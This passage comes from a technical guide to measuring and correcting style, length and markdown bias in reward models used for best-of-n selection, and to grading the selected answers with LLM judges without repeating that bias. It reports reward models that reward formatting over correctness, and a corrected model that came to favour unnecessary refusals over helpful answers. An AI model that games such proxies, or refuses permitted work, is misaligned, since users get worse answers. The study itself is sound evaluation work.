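where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Skywork figures give g ≈ 0.57 and b ≈ 0.66, so the style bonus was slightly larger than the average lead from being correct.

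Much of that bonus is for length. In the chat section, correct answers average 40 tokens in the concise style, 351 in the detailed style and 423 with markdown. Two of the three hard comparisons set a concise answer against a detailed one, and only the third comes close to testing markdown alone. Even in that comparison, correct safety answers average 172 tokens in the plain version and 385 with markdown. Markup symbols can't account for a difference that large, so GPT-4o probably removed some content along with the formatting. To measure the effect of markdown, researchers should report the nine cells separately and strip the markup with a script.

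Newer reward models do much better. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists BR-RM-Qwen-8B, a generative reward model, at 91.7, 87.3 and 76.1 percent on the three splits. In the simple model, that gives g ≈ 1.05 and b ≈ 0.34, so the bonus has halved and is now about a third of the lead from content. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an overall score of 92.8 percent for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. That score is the average of the three splits, and the other two cannot exceed 100 percent, so its hard accuracy is at least 3 × 92.8 − 200 = 78.4 percent.

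The 2024 finding that leading reward models perform at chance when style opposes correctness is therefore out of date, though it still holds for many models in use. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) reports accuracy on hard comparisons of 60.0 percent for a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the same Skywork-V2 series, and 48.9 and 50.9 percent for two popular GRM models. Scores from different papers don't always match. RM-Mistral-7B, for example, has a hard accuracy of 34.9 percent in the original benchmark and 44.6 percent in *BiasReducer*. It is therefore safest to run the benchmark on the exact reward model and scoring template used in the experiment.

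### Prompt-template bias

A reward model can also favour a whole genre of answer, such as a technical article, over the one the user requested. Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace this to a gap in pairwise training. They write the learned score as

r(x, y) = r′(x, y) + C(x, ȳ),

where r′ is the score without the bias and ȳ is the typical form of the answers to prompt x in the training data. Suppose the training prompts ask for articles, advertisements, poems and so on, and both answers in every pair have the requested form. Then C is the same for both answers and cancels out of the loss, just as c(x) did in the first section. Nothing in training stops the model from settling on a high value of C for articles and a low one for advertisements.

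The bias affects selection only when the candidates differ in form. If one candidate for an advertisement prompt is written as an article, it receives the bonus the reward model gives to articles. The training data contained no such comparisons, so the model has not learned to prefer the requested form.

Wang, Shi and colleagues give an example from a reward model trained on texts in 20 formats. For a prompt requesting an advertising phrase about healthy eating, the model scored a technical article about a "smart" plate at −3.01 and an actual advertisement at −3.15, so best-of-n would have returned the article.

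To calibrate the model, they added a second output layer that reads the network's state at the last token of the prompt and predicts C. Training adds this penalty to the usual loss, with a small weight:

(r(x, y⁺) − C)² + (r(x, y⁻) − C)².

The calibrated score is r − C. After this training, the advertisement scored −4.19 and the article −5.76. A version that also separated out the effect of length scored them 4.48 and 2.51, respectively.

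The penalty must have reversed the order by changing how the network learned to score answers. Subtracting C can't have done so, because the second layer takes only the prompt as input, so C is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect which one is selected. Estimating C and subtracting it from a finished reward model's scores therefore can't fix the problem.

The evidence for the size of the bias is limited. The lead was only 0.14 points in one example, and when another prompt asked for a journal entry about the stars, the same uncalibrated model ranked the technical article last. Calibration also lowered accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons from 89.7 to 74.0 percent, although the version that also corrected for length scored 88.2 percent.

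The problem is easy to check for in a best-of-n experiment. When prompts request a format, the selected answers should comply at least as often as the answers in the full pool. If their compliance rate falls as n grows, the reward model is selecting answers in the wrong format.

### Preference for particular models' writing

Some styling is too diffuse to count, such as the turns of phrase that make a text sound like a particular language model. To measure this, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, calculated how probable each answer was under one language model, per byte, and subtracted the median for nine other models. A high value means the answer reads more like that model's writing than like the others'. They correlated this value with the rewards from five reward models, using 4,800 answers written by 24 language models.

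The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some language models. The correlations were about as large in the newest reward models as in the oldest. Fein and colleagues class this bias among those that are hard to remove with a simple linear correction, because its signal is mixed up with content.

These correlations are pooled across prompts and writers. If they were within-prompt correlations, the linear model would predict that the style of the selected answer exceeds the pool's average by the correlation times mₙ standard deviations. At n = 16, that is 0.18 standard deviations for a correlation of 0.1 and 0.71 for a correlation of 0.4. But better language models may write in recognisable ways, in which case part of the pooled correlation reflects quality. In ordinary best-of-n, all the candidates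 come from one policy and differ much less in these ways. The effect is a more serious concern when a pool mixes answers from several policies, or when someone uses one reward model to compare best-of-n results for different policies.

### Corrections from 2026

Four recent methods try to make an existing type of reward model less sensitive to style. They differ in what they change.

Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons while the reward model is scoring. They find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly, positively or negatively, with the counts of five features: length, paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the prompt. They then fix those neurons at their median values, so their activity no longer varies with the answer. If style affects the score only through these neurons, holding them constant leaves only the effect of content. They edit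 1.7 percent of the neurons in GRM, a 2-billion-parameter model, and 0.085 percent of those in FsfairX.

Sun and colleagues also intervene during scoring. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They find the ten features that respond most strongly and consistently to markdown, set them to zero and rebuild the activity from the rest. Most of the candidate features are in the first few layers, as are most of the neurons that Shinoda and colleagues found. The rebuilding is imperfect and changes the score even when no feature is removed, so a fair test needs a control that rebuilds the activity with all the features kept.

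Liu and colleagues change only the last step, the weights w that turn the network's final vector h into a score. For each attribute, they estimate the direction C in which h tends to move as the attribute increases, and then remove part of w along it:

w′ = w − λ (w · C / C · C) C.

With λ = 1, moving h along C no longer changes the score. For a new dataset, the method finds the attributes the scores depend on most and applies the matching edits. This step uses only the answers and their scores, so it would work on an unlabelled candidate pool.

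Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reweight the preference pairs in the training data and retrain the reward model. A pair's susceptibility is an estimate of how much the loss on each split of RM-Bench would change if that pair counted for more. They use the susceptibilities to find the smallest change in the pairs' weights that should achieve their target, a higher loss on easy comparisons and a lower loss on hard ones. About 5 percent of the 74,508 pairs get a negative weight, and the method swaps the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs.

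The table compares the results on RM-Bench and includes two older corrections that Shinoda and colleagues tested. The length penalty subtracts 0.001 points per character. Length regression estimates how the score varies with length and subtracts that effect.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM 2B | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| | Length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
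| | Length regression | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| | Neuron edit | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| | Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| | Length regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| | Neuron edit | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| | Reweighting, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
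| | Reweighting, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% |

The neuron edit avoids the usual loss of accuracy on easy comparisons, but mostly because it has little effect overall. It raised GRM's accuracy on hard comparisons by 1.9 points and slightly lowered FsfairX's. Shinoda and colleagues also had each reward model rank five answers per prompt, which is close to best-of-5. When the top and bottom answers differed in the amount of bold text, GRM's top answer had more in 65.3 percent of cases before the edit and 65.0 percent after. For FsfairX, the share rose from 67.1 to 68.3 percent. The plain length penalty lowered the share to 55.4 percent for GRM and 59.3 percent for FsfairX, because longer answers tend to contain more bold.

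Reweighting changed accuracy far more, raising it by 14.2 points on hard comparisons and lowering it by 14.0 on easy ones, so the overall score barely moved. Setting separate targets for each of five subject areas improved this trade-off on RM-Bench, but accuracy on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4. Some of the gain on hard comparisons is to be expected, because the method used RM-Bench to choose the weights. Hard accuracy rose from 29.9 to 65.9 percent in chat but stayed at 29 percent in code.

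Although RM-Bench varies both length and markdown, the reweighting seems to have acted almost entirely on length. The weights were lower for pairs in which the preferred answer had more bullets, with a correlation of −0.073, but among pairs of similar length the correlation was only 0.005. The method may therefore not help an experimenter whose candidates differ in markdown but not in length.

Sun and colleagues provide more relevant evidence on markdown because their method targets markup directly. It raised hard accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six Llama-based reward models. The Tulu-3 model, which had the largest gain in the main test, rose 10.3 points in hard accuracy but fell 5.5 points in easy accuracy. The method needs a ready-made autoencoder for the network underlying the reward model, and these exist for only some model families.

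Liu and colleagues raised average hard accuracy across five reward models from 52.5 to 60.8 percent. They also used one edited reward model for best-of-n with two small policies, and the selected answers were less wordy and less flattering, with similar overall quality, according to a Claude Sonnet 5 judge. Of the four methods, only this one was tested directly on best-of-n, but the test concerned verbosity and flattery more than markdown.

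An older option is to retrain the reward model with an explicit style term. Zhang and colleagues built a reward model with two outputs that add up to the score. They trained one output to correlate with the number of bold words and list items, and the other not to. The win rate of responses with bold over copies with the bold removed fell from 89.0 to 50.5 percent, and the equivalent rate for lists fell from 92.5 to 53.0 percent, with little change in accuracy on other comparisons. Deleting every training pair that contained bold or lists removed the bias equally well, but it discarded 57 percent of the data and lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points.

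Whichever method the experimenter chooses, the feature counts need repeating afterwards for all the features, since suppressing one bias can strengthen another.

### When formatting is part of the quality

All these tests assume that a formatted answer and its plain copy are equally good, but often they aren't. If the user asked for a table, the version without one is worse. Six steps for getting wax out of a tablecloth are easier to follow as a numbered list, at least on a screen that renders it. In an app that shows raw text, markdown can appear as stray asterisks and make the answer worse.

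Zhang and colleagues found that people voting on a public chatbot comparison site preferred answers with bold text and lists, though less strongly than GPT-4 did. People didn't share GPT-4's preference for emojis and links. The votes don't prove that formatting was the reason for these preferences, but a reward model trained to predict the votes would be less accurate without taking formatting into account.

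It can be hard to say whether a particular choice is a mistake. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, two answers correctly calculate the length of a building's shadow. GPT-4 preferred the more formal answer, but switched when the other was given bold headings. Since both answers were right, a clearer layout is a reasonable way to choose between them, although Zhang and colleagues present the switch as style overriding substance.

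The choice of test pairs can hide what a correction loses. One of the benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used contains only pairs in which human voters chose the shorter or plainer answer. The five reward models agreed with the voters on 33 percent of these pairs before correction and 51 percent after it. A reward model that had correctly learned that most readers prefer formatting would do badly on this benchmark. A fair test also needs pairs in which voters chose the formatted answer, to measure how much agreement the correction loses on them.

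Strong corrections can penalise useful content along with style. After the reweighting by Wang, Donoway and Murfet, the reward model became much worse at preferring a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal, with accuracy on the easy comparisons falling from 96.3 to 52.2 percent. Helpful answers are naturally longer than refusals, so a model that has learned to penalise length will penalise them too. Wang and colleagues traced most of the decline to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal.

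It makes sense to divide the prompts by whether the request or the display calls for a particular format before measuring styling effects. If the user asked for a format, the version that uses it should score higher, and a correction that makes the reward model score both versions equally has done harm. If the user asked for plain text, or the display can't render markdown, the plain version should score higher. For the remaining prompts, people can read both versions as they would appear on screen and say which they prefer.

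Even when readers clearly prefer the formatted version, the size of its bonus should depend on how much content they would give up for the formatting. In the candle wax example, a bonus of 0.2 made the reward model select bulleted instructions that left out the warning about the fabric label, though most people who like bullets would rather have the warning.

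## Grading the selected samples without repeating the reward model's bias

After the reward model selects samples, a grader compares them with random draws from the same policy. If the grader is biased toward the same formatting as the reward model, it counts the extra formatting as quality, and the measured gain is too large.

### How a shared bias inflates the gain

In the linear model from the first section, where r = q + βs, the selected answer has an expected quality (q) of mₙ/√(1 + β²) and an expected style (s) of βmₙ/√(1 + β²). Suppose the grader scores answers as q + γs. A random draw averages zero on both, so

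measured gain = mₙ(1 + βγ)/√(1 + β²),

which is the true gain multiplied by 1 + βγ.

At n = 16 and β = 0.5, the true gain is about 1.58. A grader with the same weight on style as the reward model, γ = 0.5, measures about 1.97, or 1.25 times as much. A grader that penalizes markdown equally, with γ = −0.5, measures only 1.18. For both graders, the ratio of measured to true gain doesn't depend on n, so a plot of the measured gain against n has the right shape and doesn't reveal the bias.

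The error can also reverse a comparison between reward models. The grader with γ = 0.5 correctly measures the unbiased reward model's (β = 0) gain as 1.77, but it ranks that model below the biased one, whose gain it measures as 1.97. Any grader of this kind gives its highest measured gain to the reward model whose β equals its own γ. Recovery, the share of the possible gain that selection achieves, doesn't correct the error if the same grader supplies the reference labels. The reward model with β = 0.5 always selects the answer that grader scores highest, so its measured recovery is 100 percent.

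Random errors that the grader shares with the reward model have the same effect as shared preferences. The extreme case is using the reward model's own score as the grade, since an answer wins partly because the reward model overrated it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measures this error for prompts. The winning prompt's score on the test items used to select it is higher than its accuracy on new ones.

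A grader of a different type can still share the reward model's weaknesses. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested seven LLM judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. They added irrelevant cues, such as fake citations or claims about what most people prefer, to pairs of answers. The typed models were more biased than the LLM judges released in 2026, but the same prompts misled both. The study did not test reward models, though most typed models have a similar design, with a decision layer in place of a language model's text output.

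### What each grader removes and leaves

| Grader | Format effects it removes | Format effects it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | Length, markdown, tone | Answers that its parser cannot read |
| Human raters | None automatically | Preferences for length and layout |
| LLM judge | None automatically | Length, markdown, tone, answer order, its own prompt |
| Length-controlled win rate | The average effect of length | Markdown and tone, where unrelated to length |
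| Style-controlled comparison | The average effect of each counted feature | Features that nobody counted |

An answer checker is the best choice for questions with a known answer, provided the experimenter uses the random-parseable baseline to separate the effect of parsing from the reward model's judgement. It can't grade responses to open-ended questions, such as advice about candle wax.

Human raters don't share the reward model's training history, but the reward model may have learned its preferences from people like them. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports that annotators in a widely used set of chat comparisons chose the longer answer about 70 percent of the time. The longer answers may have been better, so this doesn't show how much of the preference was bias. Matching answers by length isn't a simple solution either, because when Bellibatlu and colleagues balanced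 lengths in an early version of their benchmark, they accidentally made difficulty a confound.

A length-controlled win rate uses regression to estimate how often the selected answer would win if both answers were equally long. In its simplest form, the probability that the judge prefers the selected answer is

σ(θ + φΔL),

where ΔL is the difference in length and φ is the judge's preference for length. After fitting θ and φ to the verdicts, the experimenter sets ΔL to zero and reports σ(θ). Suppose every selected answer is about one unit longer, the raw win rate is 62 percent and φ is 0.3. The log-odds fall from 0.49 to 0.19, and the length-controlled win rate is 55 percent. The version in AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, also allows for the difficulty of each prompt and limits the influence of extreme length differences.

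Length control corrects only the average. Ayyagari (2026) points out in *Pinned and Still Unstable* that it changes no individual verdict, so it can't identify the prompts on which the reward model selected poorly. When he checked 15 expected rankings between pairs of models, length control affected the conclusions for two.

Best-of-n also makes the regression underestimate the grader's preference for style. An answer with more style needs less quality to win, so among the selected answers, more style goes with less quality, which partly offsets the effect of style on the grade. In the linear model with n = 16 and β = γ = 0.5, a regression on pairs of selected and fresh random answers estimates the grader's style weight at about 0.35 instead of 0.5. The corrected gain is then about 1.70, still above the true 1.58.

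Estimating the style weight from pairs of random draws avoids this, because selection hasn't linked the two qualities. But if better answers also tend to be longer, the estimate includes some real quality, and the correction removes too much. Landesberg found a related problem when he recalibrated judges' scores using length, which broke ties between answers without reliably favouring the better one. Recovery rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points, but the share of pairs in which the judge favoured the better answer fell by 3.7 points.

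A style-controlled comparison adds terms for headings, list items and bold text to the same regression, and has the same difficulties. Stripping the markdown from both answers before grading is simpler and leaves no markdown effect to estimate, although differences in length and tone remain.

### How verdicts depend on the judge's prompt

An LLM judge, like a generative reward model, reads the answers inside its own template. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same pair. If such reversals were equally likely on every pair, a true win rate of 60 percent would be measured as about 57 percent.

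Yagubyan then tried a second template with the same meaning on ten questions, with 20 trials per judge and template. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Judging from his reliability figures, two sets of trials with identical wording would probably disagree in about one of the 20 cases. With so few cases, the 95 percent interval for the share that changed runs from roughly 9 to 49 percent. The answers were close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. That makes changes more likely, but best-of-n candidates often differ little too.

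*JudgeSense* measures the effect of rewording prompts on a larger scale, with 880 items and 25 judges from six providers. In one pair of prompts, the first asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the second whether it is "accurate", with the same yes-or-no answer. Each judge is given both wordings twice. If its verdicts agree 97 percent of the time when the wording is identical and 92 percent when it changes, rewording lowers agreement by five percentage points.

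Bellibatlu and colleagues found instability on all four of their tasks, though it passed their threshold for practical importance on only two. Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 was the least stable task, with about three times the instability of the next. Asking for a choice between two answers is therefore probably safer than asking for a rating, although the tasks also differed in content. Larger models within a family were not reliably more stable.

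They don't interpret results for judges that repeat their own verdicts less than 90 percent of the time, because these verdicts already vary so much that a change in wording can't lower agreement much further. For example, a judge looked less sensitive to wording when it ran inside an agent system, but only because its repeated verdicts had become so inconsistent.

Changing only the layout of the judge's prompt seems to matter less. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested six wrappers with the same instructions but different headings or separators. Four judges compared answers on 50 items from an instruction-following benchmark, four times for every combination of wrapper and answer order. The table breaks down, in percentage points, the probability that two verdicts on the same item disagree when each uses a random wrapper and answer order.

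| Judge | Repeated calls | Wrapper | Answer order | Wrapper and order combined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.1 | 0.5 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 25.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8.0 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 9.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.5 | 1.8 | 11.0 | 1.7 | 16.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 8.8 | 0.8 | 16.5 |

The wrapper mattered less than answer order for all four judges. GPT-OSS's figure is slightly negative because the estimate subtracts random noise and the true effect is close to zero. These results concern formatting around the instructions, and a judge that ignores headings there may still prefer answers that contain headings. Order effects may be a smaller problem in newer models. Lukassen and colleagues found that the LLM judges released in 2026 hardly changed their verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped.

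Without the subtraction, random variation between calls would be counted as a wrapper effect. With K wrappers and R calls per wrapper and order, this adds (K − 1)/(2KR) times the variation between repeated calls to the measured effect. For Qwen, that is 5/48 × 19.1, or 2.0 points. Without the correction, Qwen would have looked more sensitive to wrappers than Gemma, at 2.5 points against 1.9. As a check, Feng and colleagues gave Qwen six copies of the same prompt. With two calls each, the uncorrected method produced a wrapper effect of 4.1 points.

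Setting the judge's temperature to zero, so that it nearly always gives its most probable reply, reduces random variation but can increase the effect of the prompt's wording. On another set of items with 48 wordings, this cut Qwen's variation between repeated calls from 35.4 to 0.6 points but raised the effect of wording from 1.1 to 5.4. If the judge chooses answer A 60 percent of the time with one wording and 40 percent with another at normal temperature, then at zero it will nearly always choose A with the first and B with the second. High agreement between repeated calls is therefore not evidence that wording has no effect.

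Some judges also fail to give a readable verdict. When Ayyagari asked for verdicts in ordinary text, his parser could not read about 24 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts but could read almost all of another judge's. He therefore required structured output from every judge in his main study. On one benchmark in Feng and colleagues' study, 82 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's outputs were invalid, and 56 percent hit the token limit. If judges write more when the answers are long, dropping unfinished verdicts would disproportionately remove comparisons with long answers.

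### Why a change of verdict format can change the judgement

Asking a judge for a yes or no instead of a rating can also change its conclusion. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) gives an example with two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. Gemma-3-12B rated their similarity 3 out of 5 but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

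Their explanation is that the model forms one internal judgement, which later layers then convert into the required format. The conversion can fail even if the judgement is sound. They traced the connections that affected the verdict in five open models on five tasks. Some components in the middle and later layers were used for both formats, while others, mostly near the output, were used for only one. Switching off the shared components destroyed the models' ability to rate. In four of the models, it generally damaged factual knowledge less than switching off the same number of random components did.

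In the most direct test, Feldhus and colleagues recorded the activity of the shared components while a model processed a prompt that deserved five stars. They then inserted that activity while the same model answered a prompt in yes-or-no format that should get a "No". If the shared components carry the judgement, the answer should change to "Yes".

In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer changed in at least 99 percent of cases on three tasks, including a test of preferences between chatbot answers. On the same preference test, it changed in only 41 percent of cases for Qwen2.5-14B and in 5 to 22 percent for the other three models, though those three had few usable cases. The rate was below 10 percent in 11 of the 24 combinations of model and task that had results.

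Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the conversion stage, partly because changing the activity in a single direction could still move the output. But they acknowledge that the supposedly shared activity may depend on the format in those cases. The evidence for their explanation is therefore strong for one model and suggestive for the rest. Their explanation also doesn't show why a judge might prefer markdown in an answer, a preference that could be part of the shared judgement.

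### Good overall agreement, poor best-of-n decisions

Researchers often check a judge by measuring how well its scores agree with reference labels over a whole dataset, which can be misleading for best-of-n. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the labels, but it chose the best of four answers only 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Most of the variation in scores was between prompts (74 percent for the judge and 81 percent for the labels), while best-of-n uses only the differences between answers to the same prompt.

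He then compared five judges on about 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation for every judge, as the linear model predicts. Overall correlation ranks the judges correctly here but overstates how well each one selects. It also rises if the test includes easy cases. Adding one deliberately bad answer per prompt to the original GPT-5 test raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21 to 67 percent, although the judge was no better at separating the other four answers.

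Landesberg's main test mixed answers from several policies, whereas best-of-n usually draws them from one. In a pilot with a single policy, the judge's overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was only 2.2 percent. The pilot had 24 prompts, so the exact recovery figure is unreliable.

A judge with this weakness can also understate the gain when used as the grader. In the main test, when two answers to the same prompt differed by 0.10 in reference quality, the judge's scores differed by only 0.018 on average. Bias shared with the reward model inflates the measured gain, so the two errors can cancel. In the earlier example, a grader that registered 80 percent of every difference and shared the reward model's bias would give a gain of 0.8 × 1.97, or 1.58, which would be correct only because the errors happened to cancel.

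Having the judge compare two answers directly helps when separate scores produce many ties. In Landesberg's test on 7,000 pairs, this reduced the tie rate from 59.8 to 3.9 percent and raised recovery from 21.1 to 61.2 percent, though the pairs included 500 easy ones that make both results look better. Direct comparison did worse than separate scores when the judge had to choose among four answers within a fixed budget, but grading a selected answer against a random draw requires only one pair at a time.

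Agreement on pairs also needs a correction for chance, because two judges that choose at random will agree about half the time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, evaluated 21 judges and concluded that uncorrected agreement overstates how well judges tell answers apart. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

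Yagubyan's two judges reached the same majority verdict on 76 percent of questions, but κ was only 0.51.

### A grading protocol

1. Use an answer checker if there is a reliable key. Otherwise, choose a judge whose base model and preference data differ from the reward model's, and preferably from a different family than the policy. A second judge from another family shows how much the result depends on this choice.
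2. Test the judge on pairs of answers to the same prompt, drawn from the policy's own pools and labelled by people. Report κ as well as raw agreement.
3. Use a script to strip the markup from both the selected answer and the random draw, keeping line breaks. Grade the original versions too. In the linear model, if s is markdown alone, the measured gain would fall from 1.97 to 1.58. Keep the markup if the user asked for it or if it makes the answer easier to use.
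4. Ask for a direct comparison in both answer orders, with at least three wordings of the judge's prompt. Require a fixed verdict format and leave enough tokens for the judge to finish. Count an even split as half a win, and decide this in advance. In Feng and colleagues' study, the choice of tie rule changed the apparent effect of temperature on accuracy by 9.8 points.
5. Repeat every call with an identical prompt. If 12 percent of verdicts change between wordings and 9 percent change on repetition, only 3 points are due to wording. With 500 prompts, three wordings, two orders and two calls each, this takes 6,000 calls for each version of the answers.
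6. Run the whole procedure on two random draws per prompt, labelling one of them "selected" at random. The win rate should be about 50 percent, with a standard error of at most 2.2 points for 500 prompts. A clear departure points to a fault in the grading, such as an answer order that doesn't balance or a parser that favours one side.

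## Choosing the format variations to sweep and reporting the gain

The grading protocol measures the gain for one combination of generation template, scoring template and judge prompt. A sweep repeats the measurement with other combinations to find out how much the gain depends on them. Even four generation templates, five scoring templates, two markdown versions and three judge prompts make 120 combinations, so the experimenter has to decide which ones to run and how to combine the results.

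### Separating nuisance changes from changes of task

A nuisance change is an arbitrary choice, such as whether to put a colon or a dash after "Question". Averaging the gain over such choices makes sense. Other changes, such as requiring JSON, setting a word limit, or asking for step-by-step reasoning, alter what the policy has to do. An average of the gains in free text and in JSON describes neither application, so each needs its own row in the results.

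*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, an early method for sampling nuisance changes. It uses a grammar to break a prompt into field names, separators, spacing, capitalisation and list numbering, then draws random combinations of them. It never rewords a field name, and if the original prompt uses the same separator twice, both must change together. These rules keep the meaning fixed and the formats plausible, but they exclude paraphrases.

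Templates written by different people need more checking. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, checked a public collection by hand and removed templates that changed the task, such as one that turned sentence completion into topic classification. Others were unsolvable. In one, the model had to say what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" was asking for, and the correct answer was listed as "other location". Any model would do badly with that template, and would therefore look more sensitive to wording than it is.

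System prompts can belong to either group. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for better system prompts for AIME, a mathematics competition. The best prompt, found by training on only two questions from 2024, raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the 2025 questions from 47.0 to 54.0 percent. Training on the other four question sets they selected for this model gave between 45.0 and 50.1 percent. The best prompt is an instruction to write out raw thoughts, including doubts and dead ends. It changes the task much as a request for step-by-step reasoning does, so it doesn't belong in an average with changes of punctuation.

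Before seeing any gains, the experimenter should decide which changes affect only the format and which also change the task. Otherwise, they may be tempted to reclassify a format as a different task because its result was poor.

### The order of the sweep

Variations that reuse the stored pool should come first. They are cheap, and they allow a selection flip rate.

| Order | Variation | New work | How to report it |
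|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scoring template | Rescore the pool | Average over nuisance changes |
| 2 | Markdown | Strip it by script and rescore | Separately |
| 3 | Answer marker | Swap it by script and rescore | Average, if the parser reads every marker |
| 4 | Length | None at first | As the selected answers' average length minus the pool's |
| 5 | Judge prompt | Regrade the selected answers | Average over wordings |
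| 6 | Generation template | Generate and score a new pool | Average over nuisance changes |
| 7 | Output constraint | Generate and score a new pool | Separately |

The experimenter starts with the scoring template because a mistake in it would spoil every later measurement. The reward model's chat markers stay fixed, since a wrong marker is an error rather than a format choice. The experimenter varies the text between the markers, such as the system prompt, the spacing or the wording of the question. Including or omitting a format instruction changes the reward model's task, so that comparison needs a separate row in the results table.

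Markdown comes next because a script can remove it without changing the words. The answer marker matters only for tasks with a final answer. Using the same marker for every candidate prevents marker differences from affecting the reward model's scores and removes one cause of parsing failures.

A script cannot shorten an answer without deleting content, so the experimenter can start with the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt, which needs no further scoring. Asking for a word limit changes the task and requires a new pool of answers.

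The judge prompt can change the measured gain, though it can't change which answer the reward model selects. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o-mini grade four language models of similar ability using 100 different judging prompts. The ranking changed under 36 percent of the prompts. The judge prompt comes after the scoring variations because the number of answers to grade depends on how many selections those variations change.

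Generation templates and output constraints come last in the sweep because each one requires a new pool of samples. Output constraints also require deciding what text to give the reward model, which is easier once the effect of the scoring template is known.

### What each sweep costs

A policy writes an answer one token at a time, so a 400-token answer takes about 400 passes through the network. A reward model that outputs a number reads the finished answer in a single pass. Sampling 64 candidates for each of 500 prompts takes 32,000 generations, and scoring them all with five templates takes 160,000 scorings. Repeating this with four generation templates takes 128,000 generations and 640,000 scorings in total.

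Suppose generating an answer takes 20 times as much compute as scoring it. A sixth scoring template for the first pool adds 32,000 scorings. A second generation template, scored with the original five templates, adds the equivalent of 640,000 scorings for generation and 160,000 for scoring. The total of 800,000 is 25 times as much. Scoring loses this advantage with a generative reward model that reasons at length before its verdict, because scoring an answer can then take as much compute as writing one.

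Three sweep sizes cover most needs. In each, the reward model scores every candidate seven times: once with each of five scoring templates, once more with the main template to measure the noise floor, and once with the markdown removed.

| Sweep | Pools | Generations | Scorings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | One policy, one generation template | 32,000 | 224,000 |
| Standard | One policy, four generation templates | 128,000 | 896,000 |
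| Full | Two policies, free text and JSON, ten generation templates for each, two reward models | 256,000 | 3,584,000 |

The minimal sweep can show whether the scoring template changes which sample the reward model selects, but not whether the gain holds under a different generation template. Testing that requires the standard sweep, the smallest that supports a claim about best-of-n under more than one prompt.

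In the full sweep, each prompt gets only two of the ten generation templates in each output format. Running all ten on every prompt would take 1,280,000 generations, five times as many. But with two per prompt, each template covers only 100 prompts. If 500 prompts gave a margin of ±1.5 points for one template's gain, 100 would give about ±3.4. The average over templates remains fairly precise, but the experimenter should rerun the worst-looking template on all 500 prompts before reporting its gain.

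Grading adds to these totals, but by less than one grade per combination, because an answer selected by several scoring templates only needs to be graded once. The number of candidates, n, doesn't need a separate sweep, because the expected result for every smaller n can be computed from a stored pool of 64.

### One at a time, crossed or sampled

A one-at-a-time design starts from a default combination and changes one setting per run. This cuts the 120 combinations above to 11: the default, three other generation templates, four other scoring templates, one other markdown version and two other judge prompts. However, it can miss cases where the effect of one setting depends on another. Suppose the gain is 6 points by default, 5 with a scoring template that omits the format instruction, and 4 when the policy must answer in JSON. If the effects added up, making both changes would give a gain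 of 3 points. But the omitted instruction matters most when the answers are in JSON, so the real gain could be 0, and none of the 11 runs would include that combination.

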